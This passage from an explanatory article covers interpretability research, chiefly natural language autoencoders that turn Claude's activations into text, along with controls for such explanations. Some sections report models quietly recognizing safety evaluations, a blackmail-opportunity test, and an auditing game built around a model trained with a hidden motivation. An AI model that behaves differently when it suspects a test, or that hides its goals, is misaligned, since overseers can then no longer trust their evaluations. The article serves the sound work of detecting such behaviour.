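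The researchers looked for signs that separate true claims from false ones. Claims about general themes were more often right than names, quotations and other details. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations for several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim before reconstruction worsened the result more, on average, than deleting a false one. This difference was noisy in individual passages, so it can't reliably show whether a single claim is true.

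All of these results concern claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter for safety, about what a model is planning or what it suspects, can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could draw an inference from the activations that the original model never drew and report it as something the original model represented.

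Asking direct questions about activations has the same problem. The researchers also trained tools to answer questions such as whether a model regards a conversation as a test. Rewording a question could shift the tools' evaluation scores by about 10 percent in either direction. One tool, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. A question also suggests an answer, which makes a guess harder to recognize.

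### Controls on the text

Nobody can read a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used indirect tests. The verbalizer's wording might have contained a code that the reconstructor could use but people couldn't see. To check, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

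The researchers also changed the model's behavior by editing explanations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, then reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference between the reconstructions to the model's own activations could make the second line end in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but this worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

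In the couplet, the edit contained the word that the model went on to write, so it may simply have promoted that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, and the resulting change in activations increased the share of odd answers more effectively than a random change did. The edit did not include odd numbers as the answer, so this is better evidence that the explanation had captured how the model represented the reward.

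A third set of tests concerns whether models recognize safety evaluations without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that explanations indicated such recognition on 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark, in 16 percent of tests for destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The method flagged two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, and both were about designing evaluations.

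When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though some of the differences were within noise. These results fit the claim that the model recognizes tests, but there is a simpler explanation: the activations may record that a prompt resembles a benchmark without the model treating it as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also derived a direction from prompts about being tested. Adding it to the activations raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure, so the verbalizer can at least detect such a signal when it is present.

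The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing recognition if the explanation for any of them mentioned a test. On an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, this method detected recognition less often than reading what the model had written, partly because the samples usually missed the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

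The tool can still help an investigator. Anthropic had trained a model to have a hidden motivation, and AI agents tried to discover it without access to the training data. They succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the tool and less than 3 percent without it. The choice of layer mattered, because a version trained on a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but did not mention the motivation behind them. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts such tools for open models, has asked researchers to contribute reliable evaluations that aren't easy to game.

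### Tests that a claim should pass

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to find hypotheses rather than confirm them. Confirming a hypothesis requires a test it could fail, and the same tests work for pictures and text. One test is to vary the prior, by changing the generator or the initial summaries, and check whether the content stays the same.

Another check is to run the method on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so whatever the method still finds comes from the architecture, the prior or the viewer. Muzellec and colleagues used this control and found the same jump in high frequencies in an untrained ResNet50. If a search guided by an untrained copy of open_nsfw also produced the hills and streams in Goh's landscapes, the scenery would be evidence about the generator and not about Yahoo's training data.

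A narrower control keeps the trained network but replaces the unit with a random direction in its activations. Offert cites a 2013 experiment by Szegedy and others in which meaningful units did not necessarily give more meaningful visualizations than arbitrary directions. So a meaningful-looking picture is poor evidence that the unit has a special role. For text, the equivalent would be to give the verbalizer activations from an unrelated passage and ask people to match explanations to passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a related comparison to decide how strongly to feed activations into the verbalizer. They compared training on correctly paired summaries with training on randomized ones. The larger the difference, the more the text depended on the activations.

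A claim should also predict responses to inputs that played no part in forming it. For the cow on grass, useful test photographs would show an empty meadow and a cow on a beach. The test should include inputs that excite the unit moderately, because the input that excites it most is little evidence of how it responds to those. A claim can also predict something other than activations, such as the contents of the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and explanations suggested that it had assumed the user was a native speaker of that language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

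Finally, researchers can change the supposed cause, in the input or in the activations, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. This tests how the network uses a unit, which no picture of the unit can show. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found that a car detector in Inception-V1 seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, and the example helped persuade many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

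An intervention that fails is harder to interpret than one that works. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activations at the end of the couplet's first line, instead of adding a change to them, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its rhyme. In the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. The intervention on Opus may have failed because the explanation was wrong, or because the researchers chose the wrong layer.
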